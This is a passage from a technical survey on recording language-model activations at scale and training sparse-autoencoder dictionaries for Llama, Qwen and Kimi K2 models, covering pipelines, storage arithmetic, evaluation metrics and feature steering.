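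*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a similar system for Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had already run their experiments on a 66-billion-parameter model, so the paper overstates the case when it describes such work on large models as previously "effectively impossible".

### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

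The most detailed public account of recording at this scale is Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026. To train a dictionary that it later used to steer Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire wanted activations from one of the model's layers for three billion tokens. It had used its own inference engine for R1, according to its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, but for Kimi K2 Thinking it modified SGLang, which it judged would need fewer changes than vLLM.

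An inference server first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which is called prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Decoding is far slower per token because the GPUs must fetch the weights from memory again for every step, while in prefill they use each weight they fetch on many tokens.

Goodfire avoided decoding during recording by preparing all the text beforehand, including model-generated answers. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model computes the same activations when processing a finished answer as it would when generating it, apart from small rounding differences. An unmodified server can generate the answers at full speed, and the text can be reused to record other layers.

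Four features that make SGLang fast also make recording harder.

*Continuous batching* merges requests as they arrive. Documents of 500, 1,200 and 300 tokens become a single table of 2,000 rows, with one activation per row. The table doesn't mark where each document begins, so the software has to keep the document lengths and use them to split the table later.

*Chunked prefill* splits long documents into chunks to limit memory use. To find a token's position in the document, the software must add the length of the earlier chunks to the row number. For example, if a 10,000-token document is split into chunks of up to 4,096 tokens, row 100 of the third chunk corresponds to token 8,292, counting from zero.

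*Tensor parallelism* divides each layer's weights among the eight GPUs that run the model. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, then the GPUs add their parts together and each receives the total. Recording before the addition gives an incomplete vector, while recording on every GPU after it gives eight copies of the same vector.

*CUDA graphs* are recordings of a sequence of GPU operations, which the server replays to save the time of launching each one separately. An ordinary hook is Python code outside that sequence, so a replay skips it. CUDA graphs help mainly in decoding, and Goodfire did without them. Ko and colleagues made copying the activations part of the graph, so their plug-in can record at nearly normal speed while a model generates text.

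Goodfire records the residual stream just after the layer adds its MLP output (h″ in the equations for a transformer layer). By then the GPUs have combined their parts, so each holds the complete vector and the software doesn't need to assemble it. The vector also contains the contributions of this layer and all earlier ones. vLLM-Lens records after the same kind of addition and saves the copy from only one GPU. When it steers, it has to change the vector on every GPU, or they would continue from different values.

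### Moving the vectors to disk

At 14,000 tokens per second, eight GPUs produce about 200 MB of activations per second from one layer. The connection between GPU and CPU can carry many times that, but the model could stall during each transfer, so Goodfire separated the model's computation from the copying.

1. The GPU copies the activations into a buffer that it has set aside in its own memory. This is quick, and the model continues with the next layer.
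2. The software adds a short record to a queue in CPU memory, noting where the copy is, which tokens it covers and what signal will show that the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread waits for that signal and moves the activations into pinned CPU memory, which the operating system keeps in one place so that the GPU can write to it directly.
4. Another thread splits the batch into documents, labels the vectors, compresses them and writes them to disk.

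The labels record the document's identifier, the positions of its tokens and the chunk number, so later programs can join a document's pieces and match each vector to its token. SGLang uses the same field names for different quantities in prefill and decoding, so a length that is correct in one phase can be wrong in the other.

### Time and storage

Goodfire ran ten machines with eight GPUs each. Their recording time was

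3,000,000,000 ÷ (14,000 × 10) ≈ 21,400 seconds, or about six hours

That is roughly 480 GPU-hours, excluding the time to generate the text. A single machine would need two and a half days. At 100 tokens per second, the job would take 347 days, slightly less than Goodfire's figure of "over a year". Goodfire also estimates that a simpler method would take close to a week on the same ten machines, which implies that its changes made recording almost 30 times faster.

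Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 entries, so at two bytes per entry the uncompressed activations come to

3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 43 TB

Goodfire stored the activations from one layer of Kimi K2 in about 33 TB, after compression saved nearly a quarter. Storage per layer depends on the width of the residual stream and not directly on the number of parameters. Kimi K2 has 125 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but is only 1.75 times as wide, and the same number of tokens from one Llama layer would fill 25 TB uncompressed. Recording every layer increases storage far more, and all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take 2,600 TB uncompressed.

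### How recording errors show themselves

Most errors in such a pipeline don't stop the program. Lin checked interp-engine against other tools on more than 50 models and found that several of those tools gave incorrect outputs, which he helped correct.

If every recorded vector is mistakenly labelled with the next token, an SAE trained on the vectors still reaches the same loss, because the loss does not depend on the labels. The mistake appears only when someone reads the passages for each feature and finds the highlighting one token off. The best test is to run some of the same documents through an ordinary library with hooks and compare the vectors token by token. If a recorded vector matches the reference vector for a neighbouring token better than the one for its own token, the labels are shifted. For a model as large as Kimi K2, debugging the code on a small model first takes less compute.

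Comparing the number of saved vectors with the number of tokens catches other mistakes. If there are eight times as many vectors as tokens, every GPU probably saved its own copy. A few extra vectors may instead come from vLLM, which often runs a few tokens past the end of the generated text before it stops, so vLLM-Lens has to trim them. Duplicates waste disk space and can also put the same activation in both the training and test sets, which makes a probe look better than it is. Incomplete vectors are harder to notice because their number and length are correct. Comparing them with the reference run reveals the error, and adding up the parts from all eight GPUs recovers the layer's true output.

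In Llama and many other transformers, a few entries of the first token's activation are enormous even when the recording is correct, apparently because attention heads put excess attention on that token. If its vector is 100 times as long as a typical one, its squared length is 10,000 times as large. In a document of 1,000 tokens, that vector then contributes about ten times as much to a squared-error loss as all the others together. Researchers therefore often leave out the first token when they train a dictionary. If similar outliers appear at the start of every chunk of a document, the server has probably treated each chunk as a new document.

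## Training dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models

Researchers can train a dictionary on activations they record from a model or download an existing one. For Llama 3.1 8B, they can download Llama Scope, which He and colleagues at Fudan University released so that other groups would not have to repeat the training.

### The 256 dictionaries in Llama Scope

The suite covers four positions in each of the base model's 32 layers:

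- the residual stream, after the MLP has added its output
- the attention output
- the MLP output
- the MLP's whole computation, for which the suite has a transcoder instead of an SAE

Each of the 32 layers has four positions, and each position has one dictionary of 32,768 features and one of 131,072, usually written 32K and 128K, for a total of 256 dictionaries. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31. The label L15R-8x refers to the dictionary for the residual stream after layer 15, with eight features for each of the stream's 4,096 dimensions.

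The 32K dictionaries have about 268 million weights each, and the 128K ones have four times as many, about 1.07 billion. With 128 dictionaries of each width, the whole suite comes to

128 × 0.268 billion + 128 × 1.07 billion ≈ 172 billion weights

At 16 bits per weight, the suite would take up about 344 GB, more than twenty times the size of the model it describes. Most projects need only one or two of the dictionaries, which take up 0.5 GB or 2.1 GB each.

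### How the Fudan group trained them

Llama's training data is undisclosed, so the group used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They cut each document at 1,024 tokens and left out the activations of the special tokens marking its beginning and end.

They also avoided storing activations on disk. The model fills a buffer in memory, the software shuffles it, the SAE trains on half of it, and the model then refills that half. Shuffling matters because tokens from the same document tend to have similar activations. One A100 is enough to train a dictionary for an 8B model this way, whereas saving the activations first would take about 2 TB of fast storage. However, the model has to process the text again for each additional dictionary at the same position.

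The SAEs are of the TopK type, which keeps only the K strongest features for each token. He and colleagues set K to 50 and changed how the SAE ranks the features. If d_i is feature i's column in the decoder matrix, the SAE computes

a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

score_i = a_i · ‖d_i‖

and keeps the 50 features with the highest scores. The score is the length of the vector that the feature would add to the reconstruction. For example, a feature with strength 2 and a column of length 0.5 would add a vector of length 1. A feature with strength 1.5 and a column of length 1 would add more, so it ranks higher despite its lower strength.

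OpenAI's earlier TopK design resets every column to length 1 after each training step, which the weighted rule makes unnecessary. In a direct comparison, the weighted rule also explained at least 0.05 more of the variance, but He and colleagues suspect a bug in their implementation of the older method, so the comparison is weak evidence about which rule is better.

If K is 50 from the first step, many features never rank in the top 50, so they receive no gradient from the reconstruction error. The group therefore started with K at 4,096 and lowered it to 50 over the first 10% of training. In a test at layer 15, almost all features were active throughout training with this schedule. Without it, they began to activate only about a third of the way through. Both runs reached the same final error, but the run with the schedule reached it sooner.

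Activations are longer in some layers than in others, which would normally call for different training settings. To use the same settings everywhere, the group multiplied each position's activations by

S = √4096 / (average length of x)

which brings their average length to 64. After training they adjusted the dictionary's weights to undo this scaling, so users can feed in activations exactly as the model computes them. They also rescaled the decoder columns to length 1, so a feature's strength now equals the length of the vector it adds.

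Finally, they replaced the TopK rule with JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's strength if it is above a threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. They chose θ so that an average of 50 features pass per token. TopK turns off the feature ranked 51st however strong it is, whereas a threshold considers only each feature's own strength. This also lets complicated tokens have more active features than simple ones. The switch made almost no difference to reconstruction.

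### L0, explained variance and delta LM loss

He and colleagues evaluated the dictionaries on 50 million tokens of text that they had kept out of training, using three measures.

A lower *L0*, or fewer active features per token, leaves less to interpret but usually makes the reconstruction worse.

*Explained variance* measures how much of the activation the dictionary rebuilds. The paper defines it as

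EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Unlike most definitions, this one does not subtract the average activation from x in the denominator, so it gives higher scores. If the average activation accounts for half the typical squared length of x, and the reconstruction misses 30% of that squared length, the paper's formula gives 0.70. The usual formula gives 0.40, because the reconstruction misses 60% of the variation around the average. Scores computed with different formulas are not comparable.

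*Delta LM loss* measures how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x. It is the model's loss with the replacement minus its ordinary loss. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. An increase of 0.162 therefore means that p falls by about 15% on a typical token, since e^−0.162 ≈ 0.85.

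### What the evaluation found

The TopK dictionaries had an L0 of about 50, compared with about 150 for the older ReLU design, which relies on a sparsity penalty, and their explained variance and loss were equal or better. Wider dictionaries did better than narrow ones at the same L0. At layer 15, the dictionaries explained only roughly 70% of the variance in the activations.

He et al. write that dictionaries for the residual stream generally score best on all three measures, but in their plots delta LM loss is far lower for attention outputs. This is expected because an error in reconstructing one attention output affects a small part of the residual stream, while an error in reconstructing the stream itself affects everything the earlier layers have added to it.

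To see whether people could understand the features, the group picked 768 at random from three layers, half from TopK dictionaries and half from the older kind. GPT-4o read the 20 passages that most activated each feature, described the feature and scored its consistency from 1 to 5. The two kinds of dictionary scored about the same. The researchers also checked some features by hand and found no discernible pattern in about 10% of them. Both checks used only the strongest activations, and a feature that looks clear in those passages may be much less clear where it is weakly active.

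A wider dictionary could do better simply by giving common combinations of features their own entries. To look for new features, the group started from a feature that responds to harmful historical events and examined its closest neighbours in three dictionaries. The 128K dictionary had a feature active only on Brexit, while the most similar feature in the smaller dictionaries covered historical movements in general. This example shows that widening a dictionary can separate out a specific topic, though it covers only one cluster at one layer.

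The group also tested documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times as long as any in training. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The documents came from a different collection, so some of the increase may be due to the kind of text rather than its length.

### Using a base model's dictionary on the instruct model

Many researchers want to study Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but *Llama Scope* trained its dictionaries on the base model. It tested the residual-stream dictionaries on the instruct model's activations from 4,000 real chat histories and found no significant rise in L0 or loss except at layer 31, the last. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, whose base dictionaries worked on the instruct version at every tested layer except the deepest. Fine-tuning may change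 the final layers most because they are closest to the model's choice of words, but neither paper established the cause.

At layer 15, the wide dictionary increased the loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruct model. The text also differed between the two measurements, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the dictionary fits the instruct model better. He and colleagues think that predictions in chat are less sensitive to a damaged activation. A fair test would apply two dictionaries, one trained on each model, to the same chat activations.

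Google ran such a test for *Gemma Scope* (2024), its suite for the Gemma 2 models. On 1,024 answers written by the 9B instruct model, the base model's dictionaries increased the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the instruct model, but did worse on unexplained variance. The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features activate, and adds some chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, a dictionary could miss those features and still have a good delta LM loss.

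Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. They trained dictionaries on six base models, including Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, using two billion tokens of SlimPajama. When they switched to chat text but kept the base model, unexplained variance rose by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%. Dictionaries trained on the chat models and chat text outperformed the transferred ones by about 9%, although they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

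The base dictionaries for Qwen2.5 barely got worse. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Alibaba has not released the data.

### How Alibaba built Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's own model developers can avoid that problem. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the dictionaries they released in May 2026 for seven of their models.

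| Model | Type | Layers | Residual stream width | Features | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | base | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | base | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | base | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | base | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | instruct | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50, 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | base, MoE | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 or 100 |
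| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | base, MoE | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 or 100 |

The release has 14 groups of dictionaries, two per model. Each group contains one dictionary per layer, trained on the residual stream after that layer, for a total of 544. For the five dense models, the two groups differ only in K, so comparing them shows the effect of a larger K. For the mixture-of-experts models, the wider 128K dictionaries also have the larger K, so comparing the groups can't separate the effect of K from that of width.

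The MoE models could use the same kind of SAE as dense models. Their experts add their outputs to a residual stream, which every transformer has, and the SAE reconstructs that stream without any information about which experts the router chose. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, but both have residual streams of 2,048 numbers, so a 32K dictionary has 134 million weights for either model.

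Training used the TopK rule with an auxiliary loss for dead features, which are features that have stopped activating. This loss trains them to reconstruct what the active features missed, which gives them a gradient so they can become useful. By the end of training, almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of dead features. The Qwen team also removed activations with extreme norms, which were most common at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

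The most distinctive part of the recipe is the text, which came from Alibaba's own pretraining data. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training uses them for whatever helps reconstruct the most common activations. If a programming language or a kind of synthetic exercise was common in pretraining but is rare in the dictionary's text, the model may represent it in detail while the dictionary has no feature for it. The Qwen team could sample from the same mixture the model was trained on. Outsiders can download the resulting features but not the text, so they can't retrain a dictionary on the same data to see which features come back, or check how often a missing feature's subject appeared.

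It is unclear how much this advantage is worth. The team's account of the training includes no token counts, reconstruction scores or comparison with public text. The team concentrated instead on applications such as steering and data selection. The advantage should be smaller for the 27B instruct model, which was trained further on conversations.

### What outsiders use in place of the training data

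Most outside groups train dictionaries on a public collection of text. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trained dictionaries for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on a sample of the pretraining text of SmolLM2, an unrelated model, using a library's default settings.

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the model itself had generated. They prompted it with only the token that marks the start of a document, and collected 180 million tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. They reasoned that a model's own writing should reflect its training data and contain nothing it can't represent.

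Across several models, SAEs trained on self-generated text did better than those trained on web text in 12 of 18 tests in which a probe classified text from the SAE's output. In five of seven models, they also had fewer features that were active on random strings of tokens. But their features were no more reproducible. When two SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B were trained from different seeds, 9.1% of their features matched if the training text was self-generated, compared with 9.4% for the web collection FineWeb and 10.7% for the Pile, an older mixed collection. One weakness of the self-generated text was its lack of variety, since Llama's documents began with only about 10% of the tokens in its vocabulary.

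For chat models, the training text can determine whether a dictionary contains the feature a researcher wants. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features each on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other with the same amount of chat data. On chat text, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance with 57 active features, while the Pile dictionary explained 75% with 75 active features. The Pile dictionary did better on text from the Pile.

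Those averages understate the difference for refusal. The researchers subtracted the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, and tried to rebuild that direction from a few features. A single feature from the chat dictionary did better than 32 from the Pile dictionary. Web text often discusses harmful subjects but rarely contains harmful requests to an assistant, and the Pile dictionary's closest feature seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text also beat one trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the text mattered more than the version of the model, as Galichin and colleagues also found. The experiment used one very small model and one training run per dictionary, so the effect may be larger or smaller in an 8B model.

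How researchers feed in the text may also matter. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, point out that many groups join documents and cut them into blocks of equal length, so a token can attend to an unrelated conversation earlier in its block. They processed each chat separately. On the instruct version of Llama 3.2 3B, they rated 21.1% of the resulting features as high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two dictionaries trained on blocks. They list Llama Scope among the suites that use blocks, but He and colleagues report that they cut each document separately when training it.

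### A second suite for Qwen3

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), from another group at Alibaba, describes a suite of sparse autoencoders for the instruct versions of Qwen3. The suite covers attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and uses public text.

| | Llama Scope | Qwen-Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAE |
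|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B base | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B instruct |
| Positions | residual, attention, MLP, transcoder | residual | residual, attention, MLP (8B: residual only) |
| Layers | all | all | all (8B: 0 to 8) |
| Features | 32K, 128K | 32K to 128K | 16K, 65K |
| Target L0 | 50 | 50, 100 | 80, 160 |
| Text | SlimPajama | Alibaba's pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu |

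These SAEs use JumpReLU from the start of training and learn a separate threshold for each feature, whereas Llama Scope adds a single threshold after training. Training used five to nine billion tokens per model.

In Qwen3-1.7B, the dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP preserved the model's predictions better than those for attention outputs. They did well in the first two layers, much worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better after that. The reason for the dip is unknown, but He, Wang and colleagues suggest that these layers mix features more heavily. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 improved the loss but hardly changed explained variance, measured as usual relative to the average activation. In Qwen3-4B, dictionaries for the MLP outputs of the middle layers had noticeably low explained variance, yet MLP dictionaries damaged the model's predictions less than attention dictionaries, which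 had reconstructed their activations well.

The public text makes this suite easier to reproduce than Qwen-Scope. But FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, so the dictionaries were trained by running the chat model on text that is nothing like chat. The results on refusal in Qwen 1.5 suggest that the dictionaries may lack some of the features that make an instruct model worth studying. For Qwen3-8B, the suite covers only the first nine of 36 layers and has no full evaluation. The paper calls the suite a release, but promises the code and weights only "in the coming months".

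### Reusing a dictionary or training one

A released dictionary is the natural starting point if one exists for the right model and position. It needs no training, and other researchers can look up the same feature by its number. This common reference is valuable because separately trained dictionaries can learn very different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose) found that only 30% of the features in a 131K dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared between runs with different seeds.

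Before relying on the dictionary, researchers should run a few hundred of their own documents through the model and compare L0, explained variance and delta LM loss with the same measurements on text like the dictionary's training data. If L0 is much higher or explained variance is lower on their documents, the dictionary doesn't suit the text. The refusal experiment showed that good averages are not sufficient, so it is also worth computing a direction for the concept, as that experiment did, and checking whether any feature points in nearly that direction.

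If the dictionary fails these checks, training a new one may take less data and compute than people expect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, for three models including Qwen3-8B. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to what 500 million tokens achieved. For a 32K dictionary at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, running the first 16 layers and training the SAE takes roughly 9 billion operations per token. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, 50 million tokens would take about an hour, and perhaps a few hours in practice.

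Researchers who choose their own text must also decide which activations to keep. Ghosh and colleagues found that a random sample preserved reconstruction best. Picking activations that differed as much as possible from one another usually produced features that a language model could describe more accurately, but made reconstruction somewhat worse.

A compromise would be to continue training a released dictionary on the new kind of text. He et al. suggest this for long documents, and *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests it for specialized subjects, but both leave it to future work.

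A dictionary should be trained on more text if the argument depends on particular features. In one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same feature in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They found that 2% of features were recovered after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Recovery also improved with more data in Qwen3-8B. Before presenting a feature as part of how the model works, a researcher should retrain the dictionary with another seed and more text, and check whether the feature reappears.

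## Training dictionaries for models of 70 billion parameters and more

The largest model in Alibaba's suite has 35 billion parameters. Goodfire has trained dictionaries for three larger models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, using a single layer of each.

### Why one layer

The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, so a dictionary of 65,536 features has about 1.07 billion weights. Training the dictionary takes about 6.4 billion operations per token, roughly six for each weight. Running the model as far as layer 50 takes about 89 billion, so almost all the arithmetic in training a dictionary for one layer goes into running the model.

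Recording more layers during the same run adds little arithmetic, but each layer needs its own dictionary. Dictionaries for all 80 layers would have 86 billion weights, more than the model itself. Covering all the layers would take about seven times as much arithmetic in total as covering one. The activations for a billion tokens would fill 1,300 TB instead of 16 TB. The Fudan group's method of training from a buffer avoids the storage, but then the GPUs must hold the dictionaries as well as the model. Someone also has to label and check the features in every layer.

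*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) trained dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, each with 8,192 features, the same as the number of dimensions in the residual stream. If the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a dictionary this small must merge or omit some of them.

### Why larger models need more text

Large models represent more concepts and draw finer distinctions, so Goodfire argues that their dictionaries need more and richer text. It says small models need tens of millions of tokens and a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. These figures come from its experience, and it published no experiment comparing the two. The figure for small models agrees with what Ghosh and colleagues found for reconstruction, although they needed far more text to recover the same individual features.

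Making the training data more varied without adding tokens can make a dictionary worse. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (September 2024) reports that mixing web text with several kinds of chat and instruction data produced features that covered more subjects, but many more of them were dead or rarely active, and the live ones seemed less useful for steering. Goodfire suspects that people can recognize what a feature represents before training has made it accurate enough to steer with. In a more varied dataset of the same size, each feature gets fewer examples. A feature active once in a million tokens has 50 examples in 50 million tokens and 3,000 in three billion.

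Even a very large dictionary can miss much of what a model uses. OpenAI's *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute when a dictionary's reconstructions replaced its activations. Goodfire released no comparable figure with its dictionaries. Outsiders have to run the model themselves to measure one, and few can run R1 or Kimi K2.

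### The Llama 3.3 70B dictionary

Goodfire published its 70B dictionary in January 2025, together with one for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are for the instruct models.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 of 32 | 50 of 80 | 37 of 61 | one, number not published |
| Features | 65,536 | probably 65,536 | 28,672 (mathematics) | not published |
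| L0 | 91 | 121 | 128 (mathematics) | not published |
| Training text | LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | reasoning data; OpenR1-Math | 3 billion tokens, sources not published |
| Weights public? | yes, some features removed | yes, some features removed | yes, two dictionaries | no |

The three numbered layers are all about 60% of the way through their models. The width of the 8B dictionary comes from *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which used that dictionary. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries and testing their features, has a page for feature number 65,498 of the 70B dictionary, which is consistent with a width of 65,536.

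Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports an L0 of 121 active features for the 70B dictionary and 91 for the 8B dictionary, but gives no reconstruction scores. The higher L0 may mean that the larger model represents more concepts at once, or it could result from the training settings. Goodfire broadly repeated its Llama 3 method for the 70B model, and that method uses the older ReLU design, in which L0 depends on the weight of the sparsity penalty. Relative to the width of the residual stream, which is 8,192 dimensions in the 70B model and 4,096 in the 8B model, the 70B dictionary is the sparser of the two.

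Goodfire chose that design partly because TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries seemed to contain some features that are active very often. But a penalty on total strength is the same for one feature of strength 1 as for two duplicates of strength ½. Goodfire often found "echo" features, which respond to similar text, in its Llama 3 8B dictionary. Raising one was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often required turning down several.

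The training text, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million real conversations with chatbots. In Goodfire's work on Llama 3 8B, features learned from web text transferred poorly to chat. The company's explanation is that web text lacks the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, and many features that control aspects of a reply, such as its style, are active on those tokens.

Training the dictionary on chat data still produced a wide range of features in the 70B model. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows clusters for biomedicine, physics, programming, cognitive biases and the sounds and letters of words. Small clusters far from the rest represent text that recurs in almost every chat, such as the statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date, which the dictionary may have memorized. Goodfire had not checked whether features with closely related labels affect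 the model differently.

### The pirate-speech test

To steer with one feature, Goodfire changes its strength and leaves the rest of the activation alone. If feature i has strength f_i(x) and decoder direction d_i, setting its strength to z gives

x′ = x + (z − f_i(x)) · d_i

Whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in x′, so an imperfect dictionary doesn't damage the activation just by being used.

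Goodfire showed how steering strength affects the 70B model's answers by asking about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate. At a strength of 0.4, a few pirate expressions appeared. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and the score rose sharply. Most facts were still correct at 0.6, though the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the model gave some quantities in nautical units such as knots, with far smaller values. At 1.4, the score was still high although every factual claim was false.

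Claude was not told to check the facts, so its high score was reasonable, but the score does not measure whether steering worked. Someone who picked a strength by the score alone could easily choose 1.4, when 0.5 already gives the full style with little damage. Goodfire suggests asking the grader about factual accuracy too, perhaps as a separate score. A separate score seems better, because in a combined one a gain in style could offset a loss of accuracy. Goodfire also warns that graders may miss other problems and that researchers still need to read the answers.

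The demonstration used one feature and one question, so the thresholds may differ for other features and questions. Goodfire doesn't know why raising a style feature damages the model's recall of facts. The strengths are settings in Goodfire's interface and may not correspond to the raw values in the downloaded dictionary.

The same weakness may affect how Goodfire judged its dictionaries. For the January release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored steered answers from 0 to 10 on coherence and relevance to the task. Some prompts asked for factual knowledge, but neither criterion measures whether an answer is true.

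### The features Goodfire removed

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one before releasing them, or roughly 20,000 and 2,300 features if both dictionaries have 65,536 entries. These figures include both harmful and dead features, which Goodfire didn't count separately. The difference therefore doesn't show that the 8B model has more harmful concepts, since its dictionary may just have had more dead features.

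Goodfire's *Our Approach to Safety* lists dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours as the targets of the company's filter. Most of the harmful features came from graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data. Safety researchers can ask the company for the full dictionaries.

For anyone without that access, a missing feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A researcher who looks for a feature about planning a crime and finds none can't tell whether Llama lacks the concept, the dictionary never learned it, or Goodfire removed it. This matters most in safety work, where researchers often study harmful concepts. The dictionary may also reconstruct harmful text worse than its average error would indicate. A researcher can check this by comparing the reconstruction error on harmful and harmless requests of similar length.

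The removal probably does little to prevent misuse. Anyone who can run Llama 3.3 70B can use contrasting prompts to compute a direction for a harmful concept, without a dictionary. Goodfire itself thinks these models aren't capable enough for published dictionaries to meaningfully raise risks such as biological attacks or mass persuasion.

### Steering and classification call for different dictionaries

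According to Goodfire, steering works best with narrow, sparse dictionaries from around the middle of a model. Classification probably benefits from wider ones, taken from early or late layers depending on the task.

A likely reason is that widening a dictionary splits broad concepts into specific ones. In a narrow dictionary, a single feature may stand for formal writing in general, and raising it changes the whole style. A wider dictionary might have separate features for legal, academic and diplomatic writing, so raising any one of them has a narrower effect. A classifier can weight all three separately, so it loses nothing from the split and may gain precision.

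The evidence for this tension is thin. Goodfire says that it prefers narrow dictionaries from experience and that wide ones are likely better for classification, but it published no comparison of widths or layers. It also relied mostly on language models to grade steering, and the pirate test showed how such grading can miss damage.

Goodfire mentions two techniques that might resolve the tension. A crosscoder learns one set of features from several layers together. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first features must reconstruct the activation reasonably well on their own, and later ones add detail. Researchers could steer with the first, broad features and classify with the full set.

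### After the hosted interface closed

In December 2024, before it released the weights, Goodfire opened Ember, an API that ran both Llama models on its servers. Users could look up the labels of features and use the features to steer the models or build classifiers. Goodfire acknowledged that the right feature and steering strength are hard to find in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, and Ember included a tool that chose both from a short description of the desired behaviour.

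By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated the interface and the demonstration pages. The dictionaries remain available to download, but Goodfire's model card for the 70B dictionary, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, directs users to Ember for the feature labels. Researchers can still repeat experiments that used the downloaded file, but experiments that relied on Ember now have the same problem as those on a closed model that has been withdrawn.

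Neuronpedia added the 70B dictionary in November 2025. Its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* describes labels, example passages, steering and a way to find the strongest features on a user's own prompts. A request can include four prompts of up to 256 tokens, so 10,000 short prompts would take 2,500 requests. A researcher could manage that for a small study without a GPU.

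The examples on the site come from 10,000 chat prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. A feature that is active once in a million tokens would have about one example, and a feature that depends on a long conversation may have none. Some labels are also very general, such as "material", which a small Gemini model gave to feature 65,498.

A dictionary's output can need a lot of filtering, as it does in *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models. Its software runs 50 prompts through a version of Llama 3.3 70B and keeps the 50 strongest features for each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 then discards features that concern only syntax or other low-level properties, along with tokens whose features don't form a coherent group. The AI agent investigating the model receives only the remaining features.

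In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used dictionary features to steer models off topic. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly interrupted itself and returned to the question in 3.8% of cases, more often than smaller Llama and Gemma models did.

### What a single layer cannot show

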